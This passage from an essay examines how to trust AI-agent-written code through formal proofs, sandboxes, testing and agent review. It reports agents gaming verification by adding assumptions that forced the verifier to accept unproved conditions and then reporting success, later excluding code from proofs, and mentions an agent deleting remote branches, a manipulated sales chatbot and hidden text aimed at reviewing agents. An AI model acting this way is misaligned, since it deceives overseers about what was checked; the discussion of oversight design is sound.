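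People also have to examine the assumptions behind a proof. The agent that wrote SafeJIT's description of how the operating system behaves assumed that memory addresses would always be small and that the processor would always see newly written code. Neither is always true, and the engine had bugs in both places that the proof did not reveal. The researcher then asked an agent running on a different model to attack the safety claim, and it found both problems within minutes.

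Some assumptions are deliberate shortcuts. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove several conditions, it added statements that made the verifier treat them as true, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents began excluding whole sections of code from the proof. Software can list such exceptions, but a person may have to decide which are legitimate, since code that handles network connections often needs an exception.

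Agents have also produced a proved version of the compression library zlib in Lean. One of the main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. It first covered data under a gigabyte and, in slides from Lean (2026), covers data up to any limit the user sets. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that never compressed anything. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes (2026) removed the proofs and documentation and had an agent attack the code with 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs, which every Lean proof assumes is correct. It also found a crash in a file reader that nobody had proved anything about. Testing is therefore still useful after a proof, especially for code that the proof assumes is correct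 or doesn't cover.

Specifications can be shorter when they cover a narrower question. Meijer proposes that an agent write its plan as a program, which a solver checks against a company's rules before the plan runs. In one example, a customer talked a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for $1. A rule that no car may sell for less than its minimum price fits in a sentence that the dealer can read. Checking the plan against that rule would prevent the sale, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes that no rule covers.

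### Running unread code where it can reach little

A monitor can also let code run without knowing what it does, if the worst it could do is tolerable. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the folder where the agent is working and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are needed, because code that could reach any server could send out a user's private keys, and code that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network. The operating system enforces the limits on every program that a command starts, so they apply whether the code is a plain loop or a flattened function.

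Anthropic's online version of Claude Code also keeps passwords and signing keys outside the sandbox. When the agent sends changes to a shared project, a separate program checks that they are going to the permitted branch and only then adds the real credentials. A check like this would probably have stopped the agent that tried to delete branches from a remote server.

The xv6 proof also covers a sandbox. An unverified program running inside it cannot damage the kernel or change any files except those already open for it. The program can still print anything on the screen until the machine restarts, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not prove that one program cannot leak data to another.

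Four kinds of harm remain even if a sandbox works perfectly. Code can ruin the files it has permission to change, or send them to a server it has permission to contact. It can return a wrong answer that someone acts on, as the mistyped bit counter could even inside a sandbox. It can also write a program that does harm only when a user runs it elsewhere. People therefore still have to read the list of permitted folders and servers, and whatever comes out of the sandbox.

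Confinement also raises the chance of harm needed to justify refusing code. In the earlier example, refusing a harmless program cost $100 and running a harmful one cost $1,000, so refusal made sense above a 9.1% chance of harm. If a sandbox with good backups limits the damage to $50, the threshold rises to 100 / 150, or 67%, and most unreadable code could run.

### Whether people should stop reading code

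*The End of Code Review* argues that agents should replace people as the routine reviewers of code. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. The paper predicts that if companies keep requiring human approval, reviewers will either delay everything or approve code because it looks right. It proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person only for changes that are risky, novel or subject to regulation.

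Human reviewers missed so much in the security-review experiment and in Anthropic's trial that the case against them is fairly strong. Even specialists are short of time. LWN.net's *BPF in the agentic era* (2026) mentions a deluge of patches waiting for review in the part of Linux that Starovoitov maintains.

The case for agents as replacements is weaker. The paper reports no new experiment, and its main evidence is that agents went from fixing under 2% of the problems in a standard test to over 70% in about two years. But fixing reported problems doesn't show that agents can notice unreported ones. Zhong and colleagues also found that agents reviewing agent-written code have mostly been checking their own work. The paper acknowledges two weaknesses that a proof checker doesn't have: a model may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make, and text hidden in a program could manipulate the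 agent reviewing it. It recommends using several different models, and Ebner's experience supports that, although it was the researcher who thought to ask for a second opinion.

One reply is that people must be able to audit what they are responsible for. If a payment system overcharges thousands of customers, someone has to explain why, and it isn't enough to say that an agent approved it. The paper responds that people should apply ethical scrutiny when they set requirements and when they monitor software after release, and that a named person should approve the riskiest changes.

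The reply is right about audits, but that doesn't mean someone must read every line of code before it runs. A person who approves code without understanding it can't explain it, even though they can be blamed for it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich haven't read the 1.6 million lines of proof, but they understand the theorem, so they can say exactly what they are vouching for. Similarly, Philipp wrote none of the code but reviewed the specifications and caught the agent's shortcuts.

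Most code that agents write has no proof of correctness, and often no specification beyond a sentence or two from the user. The program itself is then the best record of what happened, so an auditor needs to be able to read it. The auditor could ask an agent for a plain version after something goes wrong, but would then have to show that this version matches the program that ran. It is easier to have the agent write readable code from the start and keep a copy, even if nobody reads it before it runs.
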